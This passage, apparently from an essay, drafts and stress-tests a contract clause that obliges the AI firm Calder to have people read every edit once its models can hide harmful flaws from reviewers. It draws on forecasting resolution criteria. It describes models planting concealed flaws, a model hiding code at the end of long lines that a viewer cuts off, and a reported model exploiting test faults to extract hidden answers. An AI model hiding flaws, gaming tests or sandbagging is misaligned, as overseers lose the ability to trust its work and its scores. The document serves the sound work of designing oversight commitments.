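Calder and Marlow can respond by changing the votes, so that two of the panel's three members can make the promise due but all three must agree to cancel a trigger. Suppose the panel then corrects 85% of missed triggers but only 50% of false ones, and turns 6% of right answers into false triggers and 1% into missed ones. The expected loss falls to 0.55. A lone judge told to lean towards caution would improve too, so this result doesn't show that the combined criterion is better. But Calder's engineers can also act on the number the same week, and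 the parties choose the combined criterion with the uneven vote.

### The first draft

> 1. **Purpose.** A person must read every edit once a Calder model can reliably hide harmful flaws from the reviewers Calder employs at the time. Reading means looking at every changed line before anyone uses the software. The panel applies clauses 4 to 7 according to this purpose.
> 2. **Number.** The promise comes due when a Calder model averages 20 or more undetected flaws out of 100 over five runs of version 1 of the test, conducted by Northgate Laboratory. Calder submits every model before the model edits training software, and does not weaken or withhold a model to keep its score down. Only runs that finish from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031 count, and only if Northgate publishes the results by 31 March 2032. Calder starts reading within seven days of publication. The score becomes final after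 thirty days, including any correction Northgate has made by then.
> 3. **Panel.** Ines Okafor chairs. Calder has chosen Priya Nair, and Marlow has chosen Jonas Weld. Each member has two named successors. If a member dies, resigns or cannot serve, the next successor takes the seat. If none is left, the arbitration institute named in this contract fills it.
> 4. **Override.** Either party may ask the panel to depart from the number. The only ground is that the score misstates whether a model can do what clause 1 describes. Cost, delay and the conduct of rivals are not grounds. Two votes make the promise due, and three cancel it. Three votes can also end the duty later, if Calder's models can no longer reliably hide harmful flaws from the reviewers. Members decide what is more likely than not and give written reasons.
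> 5. **Examples.** The promise is due if a model scores 3 but had hidden a dozen harmful flaws in its real work. It is also due if two models together hide flaws that neither could hide alone. It is not due, once the panel confirms this, if a model scores 35 but the reviewers' current tools catch all 35 flaws. It is not due merely because reviewers miss ordinary bugs that no model planted.
> 6. **Loss of the source.** If Northgate stops running the test, Calder has ninety days to find another laboratory that will run version 1. If it finds none, Calder reads every edit from the ninety-first day.
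> 7. **Deadline.** The panel rules within 45 days of a request. If it does not, the result under clause 2 applies. The last day for a request is 31 May 2032.
> 8. **Amendments.** Both parties must sign. An amendment applies only to models that Calder submits at least ninety days later. While a request is pending, or once any model has scored 15, an amendment also needs all three panel votes. A public log records the date, the author and the reason. Northgate reports the next model's result under both the old and the new wording.

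### Where the wording comes from

Forecasting platforms have written thousands of resolution criteria and published advice on writing them. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the criterion was met. Clause 2 passes, but Clause 1 fails because someone who knew everything about 2031 would still have to decide what "reliably" means, so the draft needs a panel.

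The last sentence of clause 1 is meant to stop the panel from treating the purpose as a mere preamble. Metaculus, for example, generally ignores a question's background section when resolving the question.

The criterion defines "reading" because one verb can cover several events. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the driverless-car company Waymo will "expand" to London, which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, months apart. Without the definition, Calder could have a person read an AI's summary of each edit and count that as reading the edit.

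Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, separates ambiguous questions from misaligned ones, which are clear but about the wrong thing. The remedies conflict because tighter wording leaves an arbiter less room to correct a misaligned question. In one of Gil's cases, the betting site Tradesports offered a contract on whether a North Korean test missile would leave the country's airspace. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Defense Department, which declined to give it, so the site ruled "no". A panel with the power in clause 4 could have accepted other evidence.

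Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* deals with the same problem by assuming that a question is about the true answer, not what the named source reports, unless the question's author says otherwise. It also warns against criteria that depend on an official body making a particular statement. One of its examples of a poor question is whether any US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is close to the criterion Rees and Pinker later adopted.

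Calder could have used a public measure instead of its own test, but public measures have weaknesses too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR also doesn't promise to measure every leading model. In March it had corrected a mistake that affected its published figures, so a contract that relied on them would have had to specify whether the original or corrected figures counted.

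Prediction market traders have had expensive arguments over that detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a Kalshi market on how many people had watched the Oscars. The *New York Times* published a figure within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi settled the market using the first. A Polymarket question about the war in Ukraine relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, someone changed the map to show Russia holding a town it had not captured. Polymarket paid out on "yes", and the change then disappeared. The thirty days in clause 2 would have allowed enough time to fix both errors, and Marlow loses nothing by waiting because Calder is already reading the edits.

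Like the EU's presumption, the number therefore holds unless someone persuades the panel otherwise. UMA's system has a similar structure, as Kota points out, because people vote only on disputed results.

Metaculus normally lets only its own staff resolve public questions, and it rejects most questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. For questions it expects to be among the most important 1%, it can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to decide. Calder's promise belongs in that class. Calder's panel meets when either party asks, whereas the panel in the AGI clause would have met only after OpenAI declared success.

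A criterion that names a judge still needs examples. In 2016 two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products for under $100 by the end of 2021. According to Gil, they eventually appointed an arbiter to define the terms, and the arbiter wasn't certain of the answer even after ruling.

Metaculus strongly discourages amending a question once forecasting has begun. It is more willing to clarify a question that has just opened, or to add detail that leaves the meaning largely intact. Clause 8 copies the change log in Metaculus' *Question Template*. The ninety-day delay rules out a late note like Polymarket's in the Strategy market.

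Before signing, the parties could also pay strangers to find faults in the draft. Gil reports that Polymarket offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for flaws in its criteria. The parties can start by testing the draft themselves on three invented future scenarios.

### Northgate withdraws the test

In March 2029 Northgate discovers that copies of the 100 programs are circulating online. Models may have trained on them, so Northgate withdraws version 1 and lets nobody else run it. Calder's latest model had scored 4. Calder can't find a replacement laboratory, and from June it pays people to read every edit.

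The draft protects Marlow except during the first ninety days, but Calder could keep paying long after 2031 for no good reason. The panel has no clear way to help, because there is no new score to override and clause 6 does not let it choose another test.

Losing a source is an ordinary risk. In the sample that Bosse and colleagues checked, three of the 100 questions had no valid answer because data were missing. A government shutdown had stopped one source, and two others had never published the required figure. In July 2025, Meta closed Papers with Code, a site that tracked the best scores on AI benchmarks and hosted 1,500 leaderboards, as Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) records. Coursera notes that the site's data are still available, but old scores can't be used to test next year's model.

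Metaculus replaces a dead source with a functional equivalent unless the question forbids it. The revised clause gives the panel that power:

> 6. **Loss of the source.** If nobody can run a sound copy of version 1, Calder reads every edit starting on the seventh day until a replacement is ready. The panel chooses the replacement by two votes within ninety days. If it cannot agree, Okafor chooses. The laboratory first runs the new test on at least three older models with reliable version 1 scores, and the panel sets the new threshold at the score that corresponds to 20. Calder keeps runnable copies of its older models for this purpose.

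Suppose three older models scored 6, 14 and 22 on version 1 and score 11, 25 and 38 on the new test. The old threshold of 20 lies three-quarters of the way from 14 to 22. Three-quarters of the way from 25 to 38 is about 35, which becomes the new threshold. Three models give only a rough conversion, so a cautious panel might choose 30.

### A model reaches 20 by a trick

In 2030 a Calder model averages 31 flaws. Northgate's records show that 19 of them got through because the model had put the harmful code at the end of long lines, which the test's viewing tool cut off. Without this trick, the model would have scored 12.

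The draft allows both Calder's view that this is a false trigger caused by a faulty tool and Marlow's reply that a model which finds a way to hide code from reviewers has done exactly what the promise is about.

A real evaluation shows how much the treatment of tricks can matter. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated its time horizon in three ways:

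| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A promise to act at 40 hours would have required action under the second and third methods but not the first.

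Counting a trick as a failure makes sense in a test of programming skill. In a test of deception, the trick may be the very ability that the test is looking for. What matters to Marlow is whether it would also fool Calder's real reviewers, and somebody can check that. The parties add a clause:

> 4A. **Tricks.** Northgate publishes each score with and without the flaws that passed because of a fault in the test. The higher score counts. The panel may cancel a trigger because of such a fault only if Northgate has tried the same trick against Calder's current review tools and the reviewers caught it.

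Under this clause, Calder reads every edit while Northgate runs the trial. If Calder's own tools also cut off long lines, the promise is still due, and Calder has learned about a serious gap in its reviews.

### Okafor takes a job at Calder

In May 2030 Okafor starts talking to Calder about running its audit department. In June Marlow asks the panel to declare the promise due for a model that scored 17, citing flaws that turned up in its real work. Weld votes for Marlow, while Nair and Okafor vote against. Okafor accepts the job in August.

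The draft replaces only a member who "cannot serve", so the clause did not apply to Okafor, who could serve and did. The uneven vote protects Marlow when Calder wants to cancel a trigger, because Weld alone can block the cancellation. It does not protect Marlow when the score is below 20 and Marlow needs a second vote.

A simple ban on members who discuss jobs with a party would create a new problem. Calder could remove Weld from the panel by offering him work. The revised clause has to make that useless:

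> 3A. **Conflicts.** A member who is offered paid work by a party, or by a company it controls, reports the offer to both parties within seven days. A member who refuses at once keeps the seat, but one who discusses the offer loses the seat that day, and the other party chooses the replacement from the remaining successors. Members take no such work for two years after their last ruling. If a member loses a seat under this clause, either party may have the new panel rehear any case decided in the previous six months or after the discussions began.

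Okafor would have lost her seat in May, and Marlow would have chosen which of her two successors heard the June request. If she had kept the talks secret, Marlow could have had the case reheard once it learned of them. The two-year ban costs her money, so the parties should pay members a retainer large enough that good candidates will still accept.
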